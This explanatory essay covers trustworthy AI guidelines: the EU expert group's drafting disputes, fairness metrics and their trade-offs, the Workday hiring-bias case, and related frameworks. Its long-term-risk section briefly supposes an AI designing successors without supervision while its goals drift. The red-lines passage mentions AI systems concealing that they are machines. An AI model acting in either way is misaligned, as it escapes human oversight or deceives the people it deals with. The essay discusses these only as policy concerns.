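# Trustworthy AI guidelines and whether ethics should be built in during development or applied afterwards

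## What trustworthy AI guidelines are and when ethics can enter a project

Trustworthy AI guidelines are documents that set out how people should build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies and companies have published them since the late 2010s. A typical one lists a few values, such as fairness, privacy and human control, then gives advice of varying precision on how to apply them in a working system. Two of the best known appeared in 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group the Commission appointed, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and applies the term to the people and organisations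 behind a system as well as the software.

People who write, use and criticise trustworthy AI guidelines disagree about whether ethical work does the most good while a team is still designing a system or once the system exists and its effects are visible. They also disagree about whether written principles change what engineers build at all.

To illustrate both disputes, suppose a firm is building a model that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The firm has told its customers, a handful of large employers, that the model will be fair.

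### Guidance and law

Nobody can fine a firm for ignoring a trustworthy AI guideline. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) called such guidelines "voluntary" by nature. She coordinated the EU's expert group and wrote that its members wanted to keep adherence from turning into an "empty PR-exercise". A government that signs up to the OECD text takes on slightly more. Most OECD instruments are not legally binding, but according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, an OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and other countries will expect the government to try to carry it out.

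Unlike guidelines, laws against discrimination bind employers, as a long-running American case shows. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He said the software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law at work, supported him when Workday tried to end the case early, and cited agency guidance on algorithms in hiring. That guidance has since disappeared, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* noted. In April 2025 President Trump also told the agency to stop using the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of its purpose. The statutes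 stayed in force, and Mobley's case continued.

### From a principle to a test

A principle is a general statement of value, such as "treat applicants fairly," which most firms would agree to. A requirement follows from a principle but is specific enough to check a system or a team against, such as "make sure the model does not put women at a disadvantage, and check this before every release." A test is a measurement that produces a number.

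The step from requirement to test is harder than it looks, because fairness has several measurable definitions. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British public bodies, lists six. Under demographic parity, the model selects the same share of each group:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

Under true positive rate parity, also known as equal opportunity, the comparison takes in only the people who are qualified:

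P(selected | qualified woman) = P(selected | qualified man)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The model selects 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. It satisfies equal opportunity because it selects half of the qualified people in each group. It fails demographic parity because it selects 30 per cent of the men and only 20 per cent of the women. If the firm adjusts the model to select 30 qualified women as well, it satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because a qualified woman now has a 75 per cent chance of being selected and a qualified man only 50 per cent.

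Choosing between the tests requires someone to decide what fairness means in hiring, which more engineering will not settle. Leslie advises teams to publish that decision in plain language. Until the firm does so, it and a critic can disagree about whether its model is fair and both be right. Equal opportunity also requires the firm to define "qualified". If it bases the definition on past managers' ratings, any prejudice in those ratings will carry over into the test.

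### The life of an AI system

Engineers divide the life of an AI system in different ways. The Alan Turing Institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* mentions two schemes with four stages each, and the OECD lists seven phases, from planning to retirement. This section also uses seven phases: choosing the problem, gathering data, training, testing, release, use and revision. Each involves at least one decision that looks technical but has ethical consequences.

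Before writing any code, the screening firm has to decide what a good applicant is. The team can't measure suitability directly, so it picks something it can measure, which engineers call the target variable. This might be the ratings people received after a year or how long they stayed in the job. If the team picks length of stay, people who left early because of illness or to look after a child count as bad hires.

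The next stage is the data, where developers decide whose judgement to treat as the truth. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, compare two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the second, a co-worker's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes. More data helped the medical model because it had too few examples, whereas the hiring model had learned from ratings that people assigned, and further ratings from the same source had the same bias.

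Suresh and Guttag express the difference in symbols. *Y* is what the team wants to know (true suitability), and *Y′* is what it has (the rating). A function *s* selects which people enter the dataset, and a function *t* turns *Y* into *Y′*. Collecting more data changes only *s*, so if the fault is in *t*, the team has to change how it measures suitability. That is much more awkward to discuss with a customer whose managers supplied the ratings.

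In training, the team chooses what to optimise. A model optimised for overall accuracy can do badly on small groups, since errors there barely change the average. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that when engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, performance falls most on under-represented cases. A firm that builds on another developer's language model also inherits that developer's choices. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (October 2026) reports that this preference holds regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant's chances may depend on which chatbot helped with the covering letter and which model the screening firm bought.

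Test results depend on who is tested. Commercial face-analysis software performed far worse on dark-skinned women than on other people, but standard tests failed to show this for a while. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the images in one common test set and 4.4 per cent in another, so software could perform badly on them and still get a good overall score. The screening firm would make the same mistake if it reported one accuracy figure for all applicants, or if it tested its product on graduates and then sold it to a supermarket chain.

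When a hiring model is released, the firm or its customer must set a cut-off for its scores, which range from 0 to 1, and decide what happens to an applicant who scores 0.4. A recruiter may still read the application, or the software may reject it automatically. The same model can therefore have very different consequences for the applicant.

Once the product is in use, the recruiters become part of the system. Leslie describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it seems objective. Some users stop looking for the system's faults, and others follow its output even when the evidence contradicts it. Users can also distrust the software and disregard useful information. The decision at this stage is how much training to give recruiters and whether to show them only a ranking or also the reasons for it and the model's confidence.

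Revision is the easiest stage to forget. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as recruiters, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each model. The older racial bias favoured white applicants, but every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or one in favour of Black applicants, and the significant gaps ran from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. On gender, the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. The researchers regard a bias in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. If the screening firm corrected for one model's bias and later switched to a newer model, the old correction could make the bias worse. The firm therefore has to decide how often to test again and who can order the product's withdrawal.

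These stages do not always follow a strict order. The OECD notes that the phases often repeat and need not be sequential. *AI system lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, likewise allows a team to return to its requirements if it finds problems after deployment, so work done after the first version of a product can also come before the second.

### Before, after and alongside

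Writers on AI ethics call work ex ante if it happens before a system is released or causes harm, and ex post if it happens after the system is built, after its release, or after the harm. Checking a finished model that nobody has used yet fits both terms, because it comes before any harm but after most of the design is done. A check that late can stop the release or move the cut-off, but it will seldom reopen the choice of target variable. Leslie applies the terms to accountability, which is "anticipatory" during design and development and "remedial" once deployment starts, and treats the remedial kind as a fallback.

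A single sign-off before the project begins is also ex ante, but the ethical work may stop after it. Ethics alongside development continues throughout the project and can change the design. Leslie's stakeholder impact assessment, a written questionnaire about who a system may affect and how, is a fair example because the team returns to the same document at three points.

Before development, the screening firm would ask which applicants the model could hurt and whether its definition of a good hire is reasonable, and it would invite public comment if the effects looked serious. Someone who had spent a year in cancer treatment might then explain what a gap in a CV can mean, while it is still easy to leave gaps out of the model. During development, once the model has passed its tests, the team would check whether it still matches the first assessment's assumptions. The team would publish the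 result before launch and set a date for the next review. After launch, it would compare the assessment with what had happened to real applicants, and retrain the model or take it off the market if they no longer matched.

Written guidance on AI seems to focus more on the later stages of a project. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to sort AI governance documents by the stages they cover. Mentions of risk clustered around deployment and around operation and monitoring, rather than data collection, which the researchers call "a post-hoc framing". Counting mentions is a rough method, though, because a passage about one stage may propose a remedy at another. For example, a passage about harm to rejected applicants concerns the use of a system, but the remedy it proposes may lie in the training data.

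### Who does the work

It is tempting to assume that early ethics is the team's job and late ethics is a job for outsiders. Timing and personnel are separate choices, and the screening firm could combine them in any of these ways:

| | The firm's own team | People outside the team |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Engineers rule out employment gaps as an input | A review board examines the plan before the firm gets funding |
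| During development | An ethicist on the team questions the use of managers' ratings | Applicants' groups comment on a prototype |
| After release | Staff compare selection rates every month | An auditor or a court examines the results |

Mobley's lawsuit against Workday raises ethical questions about software already in use. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* describes it as the first case of its kind to broadly target the screening software rather than one employer that used it. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the link to California was the allegation that Workday designs, develops and runs its screening tools from there. Lin also allowed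 a claim that the software filters people out through proxies such as gaps in employment history, which could affect applicants with disabilities or illnesses. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the claims false, and the order decided only which of them may proceed. Three years after Mobley sued, the court was still at an early stage of a dispute about the software's inputs, which a development team can examine in its first week.

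Workday also has its own bias-testing data. The applicants asked for it, but in 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reported. If an outside auditor with a duty to publish had run the same tests, the applicants could have read the results.

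## How the guidelines were written

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a strategy for artificial intelligence in April 2018. It wanted more investment, preparation for changes in the economy, and an ethical and legal framework. In June it set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for two reports: ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, and recommendations to European institutions and governments on policy and investment.

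Denmark, Finland, Singapore, Japan and Canada, among others, were already working on their own principles. Smuha, the expert group's coordinator, thought this was healthy for public debate but confusing for firms operating across Europe that want to know which rules to follow. The Commission therefore asked for something more practical than another list of values.

### Fifty-two members and nine months

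The Commission appointed 52 experts from 28 countries, including engineers, lawyers, philosophers, trade unionists and consumer advocates. It included companies because the guidelines would be voluntary and companies would have to put them into practice. The members sometimes understood the same word differently. For example, "bias" means one thing to a computer scientist and another to an ethicist.

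Industry held the most seats in the group by all three counts below, though the exact numbers differ. Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in slides for a European Parliament event. He added that only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, Loi counted 24 people from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others, such as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

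The group first met on 28 June 2018. It had until the end of the year to produce a draft and until March 2019 to finish, and it met nine times, often for two days. Commission expert groups normally get nine months, but Smuha points out that another group with the same deadline had only nine members, and the AI group also had its second report to write. Members complained about the timetable. Loi reports that outsiders also criticised the process, particularly for having 14 working groups meet in parallel.

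Smuha defends the hurry by arguing that the technology was moving quickly and that the guidelines were a starting point for debate, which the group could revise. The members had hoped to try out their practical checklist on real cases before publishing it, but they ran out of time and persuaded the Commission to test it afterwards.

### From the first draft to the final text

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February 2019. More than 500 people and organisations responded. Some found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic.

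Much of the criticism concerned the relationship between ethics and law. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) divided trustworthy AI into technical robustness and "ethical purpose", which covered fundamental rights, existing regulation and moral principles. Critics said that this confused what the law requires of a company with what the company ought to do, and that readers might see obeying the law as another voluntary commitment. The group assigned a small team of its members to find and fix passages that confused the two.

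The final text splits "ethical purpose" into "lawful" and "ethical", which join "robust" as the three published components. No component can make up for the lack of another. Suppose the screening firm from the previous section rejects people without giving a reason, in a place where no law requires one. Its system could be lawful and robust, but the firm would still have to justify withholding reasons on ethical grounds.

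Separating law from ethics left open what should guide a company where the law has not caught up, and the group chose ethics. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, disagreed. Its *Algorithmic accountability* argued for human rights instead, because they are already well defined and broad enough to cover new cases. The two positions are close, since the group derived its ethical principles from fundamental rights. But a company can more easily interpret ethical principles to suit itself, because they lack the decades of court interpretation that rights have.

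The draft had five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The first four come from medical ethics. The AI4People project had adapted them to AI and added the fifth, which it called "explicability". Its leader, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the expert group. The final guidelines keep four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The members had argued over "do good", or beneficence, and dropped it.

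They also reduced ten requirements to seven, mostly by combining them:

| Final requirement | What it includes | Where it was in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed choices, human supervision | Human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reproducible results | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and integrity, control over access | Privacy; data governance |
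| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, telling people they are dealing with a machine | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy | No separate requirement |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, handling of trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

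Only the sixth, societal and environmental well-being, is new as a requirement. The draft mentioned the environment under "do no harm" but didn't make it something a team should check. The European Commission explains the requirement broadly, including future generations and other living beings among those who should benefit or receive consideration.

Another addition was a passage on trade-offs. The drafters had admitted that principles can conflict and that "there is no set way" to resolve them. They advised organisations to have an ethics expert accompany the design, development and deployment of a system, so they clearly favoured addressing ethics alongside development. Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, and his co-authors wanted more guidance than this. They pointed out that a complete record of a system's data and decisions makes mistakes easier to trace but may compromise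 the privacy of the people in the data. If a developer explains exactly how a system makes decisions, some users may learn to game it.

In the final text, the group asks developers to weigh such conflicts and document the result. It does not rank the principles, so two careful teams could resolve the same conflict in opposite ways. But it treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and says that where a team can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

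The members adopted the guidelines by consensus in March 2019 and published them on 8 April. On the same day the Commission issued a formal communication supporting the seven requirements. The Commission has around 700 expert groups and, according to Smuha, rarely supports their reports in this way.

### The argument over long-term risk

No subject divided the members more than AI systems that did not yet exist. The draft had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", with a note that members had failed to agree on it. It named three possibilities, all of which the drafters placed in the very distant future, and gave reasons for worrying about each:

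- If AI systems became conscious, people might create a large amount of suffering without meaning to, and some systems might have a claim to rights.
- If AI systems formed their own moral judgements and acted on them, it would be harder to hold humans responsible for the results.
- If an AI system could design more powerful successors without supervision, its goals might change along the way, even if its first designers had given it good ones.

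The argument for including these harms was that even a very unlikely event can deserve attention if the harm would be great enough, and that some research now could reduce the uncertainty. Loi and his co-authors replied that the draft offered no scientific basis for assessing them. They feared that speculation would make the rest of the document less credible to its intended users.

According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Smuha does not mention a threat, but she confirms that the dispute lasted until the final hour of the final meeting before adoption. She writes that most members accepted that long-term risks deserve study, but they could not agree on whether those risks included general AI and artificial moral agents.

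The final guidelines contain a short paragraph on long-term concerns and a footnote recording the disagreement. Metzinger, who had wanted a section on these concerns, called the document "short-sighted" partly for this reason.

### The red lines

Metzinger had a second, more serious complaint. Early in the process, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are machines.

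Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had pushed for the change. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, agreed and named the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, as the main force behind it. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He was not a member, but he had worked with Metzinger on text that did not appear in the final guidelines.

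The December draft shows that the softening began before the public had seen anything. It covers all four subjects, but under the heading "critical concerns" and with many qualifications. The passage on weapons notes that they might reduce civilian harm, and the one on identification makes exceptions for detecting fraud and terrorist financing. Where citizen scoring is confined to one area of life, the draft asks for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. Elsewhere it is much firmer and says that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring.

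Smuha's account of the drafting counters the charge of industry dominance, although she does not name Metzinger. The group's rules called for consensus rather than a vote, so in her view no set of members could impose its opinion on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did. She adds that divisions on the most controversial points often had little to do with whether members came from companies, universities or campaign groups.

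The consensus rule is weaker protection than it sounds because, although it stops a majority from forcing a statement into the text, it also lets a determined minority keep one out. Firm prohibitions therefore need nearly everyone's agreement. Industry held half the seats or a little less, so it could not have written the guidelines alone, but it had more than enough weight to block a list of bans.

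The signatures are weak evidence of what members thought, because the first page of the guidelines states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. Metzinger signed and then publicly called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

Smuha's third point is better supported, but her examples are the disputes over long-term risk and the principle of beneficence. The reported threat to resign over long-term risk came from two academics, which fits her account. She does not say how members divided over the red lines, and the two members who spoke openly about that both blamed industry. But industry members were not all on one side, since Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company. Smuha and Metzinger were both defending their own part in the process, and no published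 minutes settle the matter.

The guidelines still contain a clause telling teams not to proceed "in that form" when no acceptable trade-off exists. The final text also calls some rights absolute, so Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles, and he acknowledged the clause in his own slides. Unlike a red line, though, the clause leaves the company to decide whether its own project is unacceptable, probably after it has spent money on it. If the guidelines had ruled out covert AI systems, anyone could have checked whether a company was running one. The words "in that form" also leave the company free to change the design and try again.

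### Ethics washing

Metzinger's broader accusation was "ethics washing". He meant organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, which is narrower than the common use of the phrase for any company that talks about ethics to improve its image. He told university leaders in Paris that ethics washing was going on "everywhere right now", as Times Higher Education reported, and urged universities to take the debate out of industry's hands. He had an interest in this himself, since he represented the European University Association in the expert group.

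Smuha thought the accusation was misdirected. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make binding rules. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had ruled out new ones. The same 52 people also published policy recommendations in June 2019, asking the EU to consider binding rules for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Their proposals included compulsory audits and oversight before release.

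Klöver and Fanta found some evidence of delay. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared it would not finish the ethics guidelines in time. This gave several more months to Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The delay was both a tactic and a side effect of a bad timetable, and it is hard to tell from the outside which mattered more.

The accusation has not held up well as a forecast about European law. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper proposing checks on high-risk AI before sale, and in 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, a binding law that prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The Commission says the expert group's idea of trustworthiness and its seven requirements guided the move towards legislation. No one can know whether a law would have arrived sooner without the guidelines, but they clearly did not replace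 it.

Metzinger remained critical of the process after the white paper came out. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* for Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had published the white paper without waiting for the group's final results, and that members had learned of it from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had served as "a fig leaf".

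They most liked the white paper's proposal for checks before sale. They connected it to an old idea in the ethics of technology, that it is best to build ethics in during development, and thought the checks would encourage companies to do so. But they objected that the Commission wanted the checks only in sectors it classed as high-risk, because software moves easily from one use to another and a product might do harm in a sector nobody had thought to check.

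Metzinger called the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject and far ahead of anything in the United States or China, though he seems to have believed they could have been stronger. Klöver and Fanta, despite their criticism, found them unusually concrete.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the title. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy, not machines. If a dishonest government or company acquires reliable AI, it becomes better at behaving dishonestly, and calling the software trustworthy would then give people confidence in the wrong thing.

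Loi and his co-authors had raised a similar problem during the consultation. They asked whether "trustworthy" was meant to describe the AI, the people behind it or both, and what it meant beyond "reliable" and "ethical". In response, the group added a paragraph that extends the word to the people and processes around a system throughout its life.

The objection therefore fails as a criticism of the definition, because a dishonest company's system is not trustworthy in the group's sense, however well the software works. But the definition is hard to apply. The seven requirements mostly describe what a system should do or have, and a reviewer can test a system more easily than its owner's intentions. If the screening firm's model passed every test and a customer then used the scores to weed out people likely to join a union, the customer's conduct would count against the system under the definition,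 but the test results would not reveal it.

Loi's group also asked why transparency was so prominent in a document about trust. Trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking what they do, so "trust" does not seem the right word if users have to inspect an AI system before relying on it. One possible answer is that different people do the checking and the trusting. Most airline passengers never look at a maintenance record, but they feel safe partly because an inspector does. On this view, transparency makes it reasonable for most people to rely on an AI system without checking it, because auditors and regulators can.

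Their question about updates is harder. A developer may retrain a model many times, and they asked when it stops being the system people had come to trust. The group's wide definition helps a little, because people can place some of their trust in the organisation that manages the updates. An applicant who was content with the screening firm's model last year would then need a reason to believe that the firm tests each new version properly.

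By 2020 Metzinger had softened his position somewhat. He and Coeckelbergh still thought it was a mistake to call a technology trustworthy, but they praised the Commission for holding on to the ideal.

### The OECD, UNESCO and NIST

The OECD published its principles in May 2019, a month after the EU guidelines. The two texts are similar, and the OECD also adopted the term "trustworthy AI", partly because several members of the EU group and the European Commission also served on the OECD's expert group. Governments were more involved than in the EU process, and 42 countries signed up in 2019, including all 36 OECD members. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, backed principles drawn from the OECD text.

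Wide agreement on the OECD principles meant less detail. Smuha notes that they include little on what following them involves, whereas the EU guidelines require that auditors be able to examine systems above a certain level of risk. OECD governments revised the principles in May 2024, after the spread of generative AI, adding material on misinformation and on being able to override, repair or shut down a system that causes harm. The revised version remains current in 2026 and is still only a political commitment.

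A panel of 24 experts began drafting guidelines in 2020 for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and governments then negotiated the text. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is not binding either, but it includes a plain statement that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which Metzinger had failed to get from the EU group. Governments that practise mass surveillance accepted this statement, so a red line in a voluntary text may commit governments to less than it appears to. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

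In the United States, Congress gave the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST held public workshops, published two drafts for comment and released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework lists features of trustworthy AI that closely resemble the EU's requirements, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, but most of it concerns how an organisation should manage risk, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2025 the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so the risks it covers can change with the government.

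All these frameworks include fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability as requirements, and apply them to the whole life of a system. Smuha took the similarity between the EU and OECD texts as confirmation that the EU group's approach was sound. The similarity would be stronger confirmation if different people had reached the same conclusions separately, because two documents are likely to agree when the same experts work on both.

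*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84. Most of the documents came from wealthier countries, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

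The guidelines also agreed less than their headings suggested. Transparency was the most popular principle, supported in 73 documents, but these differed on what organisations should disclose. Some called for source code, some for information about data, and others only for notice that an AI system was in use.

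## Turning principles into requirements, checklists and law

The guidelines share the principle that AI should be fair, and the screening firm has promised its customers fairness, but its engineers still need a number to aim for. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both measured by how often the model selects people from each group. If the team also counts the model's mistakes, it cannot pass every reasonable test at once, however good its engineers are.

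### The arithmetic of fairness

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one equation. It applies to any model that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the screening firm, the symbols mean:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of a group's applicants who are suited to the job.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are suited.
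- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suited applicants whom the model rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuited applicants whom the model selects.

The equation comes from counting the people selected. Suited people who are selected make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and unsuited people who are selected make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV fixes the ratio between these two shares, so p, PPV and FNR together determine FPR.

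Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply. By the firm's definition, 50 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones are suited to the job. The model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Suited | 50 | 20 |
| Suited and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuited and selected | 10 | 4 |
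| PPV | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| FNR | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| FPR | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Four in five of the people the model selects are suited to the job, in both the younger and older groups. Suited applicants also have the same chance of selection in either group. But an unsuited younger applicant is four times as likely to be selected as an unsuited older one, and the model selects half of the younger group and only a fifth of the older group.

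The firm could equalise the false positive rates, but the model would then do worse on another measure. To bring the younger group's rate down to 5 per cent while keeping its PPV at 80 per cent, the model would have to reject 40 of the 50 suited younger applicants. To bring the older group's rate up to 20 per cent without rejecting more suited people, it would have to select 16 unsuited older applicants instead of 4. Half of the older people selected would then be unsuited, and recruiters would have reason to trust the model less when it recommended an older person. The firm can avoid this conflict only if both groups have the same proportion of suited applicants or the model never selects anyone unsuited.

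Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that the second made a disparity like the first unavoidable. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rates were 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28 and 48 per cent. Putting these figures into the equation gives a nearly equal PPV for the two groups, about 62 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

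Each of these measures could reasonably be called fair, so the firm cannot decide which to equalise from the word "fairness" alone. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." One way to choose is to ask who suffers from each mistake. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep a defendant in jail for months. In hiring, a false positive mostly wastes an interviewer's time, while a false negative denies a suitable person a job. That is a reason to equalise false positives in court and false negatives in hiring, but someone has to make and defend the underlying judgement about harm.

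The harm also depends on how people use the score. If a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, the average difference in time served between two groups of people who do not reoffend equals the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a rating that added ten months would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend served 2.2 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, and a high score may be an advantage there.

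Two large groups can also have equal rates overall while subgroups within them have unequal rates. Among COMPAS defendants charged with minor offences, the racial gap in false positives persisted when Chouldechova compared people with similar criminal records. The screening firm would have to decide whether to check older women separately from older men, and how far to keep dividing the groups.

Chouldechova treated prevalence as something a developer cannot control. The screening firm has more influence over prevalence, because the firm decided what "suited" means. If it relied on biased ratings from managers, the figure of 20 suited applicants in 100 would reflect that bias, and the firm could equalise any of the rates and still treat older people unfairly.

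### The comparison with medicine

The EU group's four principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have had real influence on how doctors behave. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions that AI development mostly lacks.

Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The screening firm's customer is the employer, whose interests may differ from the applicant's, and the firm's employees answer to its owners. Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals also face financial pressure, but pointed out that strict rules limit how far they can give in to it.

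Medicine also has a long record of learning from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and the profession only gradually came to emphasise patients' autonomy. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does.

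Mittelstadt's third point is that medicine has better-tested methods than AI for putting principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from a principle such as "do no harm". They rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases, which people have tested and revised over decades. AI teams have design methods meant for a similar purpose, but researchers had mostly tried these in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

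The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but in most countries a software engineer expelled from a professional computing body can continue working.

Mittelstadt called fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what these concepts require. He concluded that agreement on a principle gives no support to a rule derived from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. Everyone at the screening firm may support fairness, but this does not show that equal false negative rates are the right target.

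One reply is that the comparison is too generous to medicine, which lacked some of these institutions when it began to write down its principles. Some appeared because a scandal had shown that good intentions were not enough. On this view, the gaps Mittelstadt described in AI reflect the field's youth and need not be permanent. He allowed that AI could develop stronger professional standards but thought it would be difficult, because large teams build the systems, responsibility is hard to trace, and developers may never see the people they harm.

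Defenders of principles also argue that Mittelstadt overlooked how principles affect professional culture. A doctor can't work out from "respect for autonomy" exactly what to say before an operation, but one who believes in it will make sure the patient understands the choice. One who thinks the doctor knows best may settle for a signed consent form. Rules on AI might similarly work better among engineers who care about the purpose of the rules. This is plausible, but it supports having principles as well as rules, which Mittelstadt could accept because he objected to relying on principles alone.

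In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful. They agreed that principles had not yet changed how people designed systems, and cited a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical help with ethical questions. But they thought agreement on principles gave developers and critics a shared standard, and they set out to sort the available tools by stage of development. Such tools would help the screening firm calculate its error rates, though Mittelstadt worried that a team with a good tool might treat the calculation as the decision itself.

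*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took up the comparison with medicine and raised the practical problem of who would bear the duties. Medicine can impose them on licensed doctors. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to focus more on companies and their business models than on the character of individual engineers. EU law later placed its main duties on companies and did not create a licence for developers.

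### The assessment list

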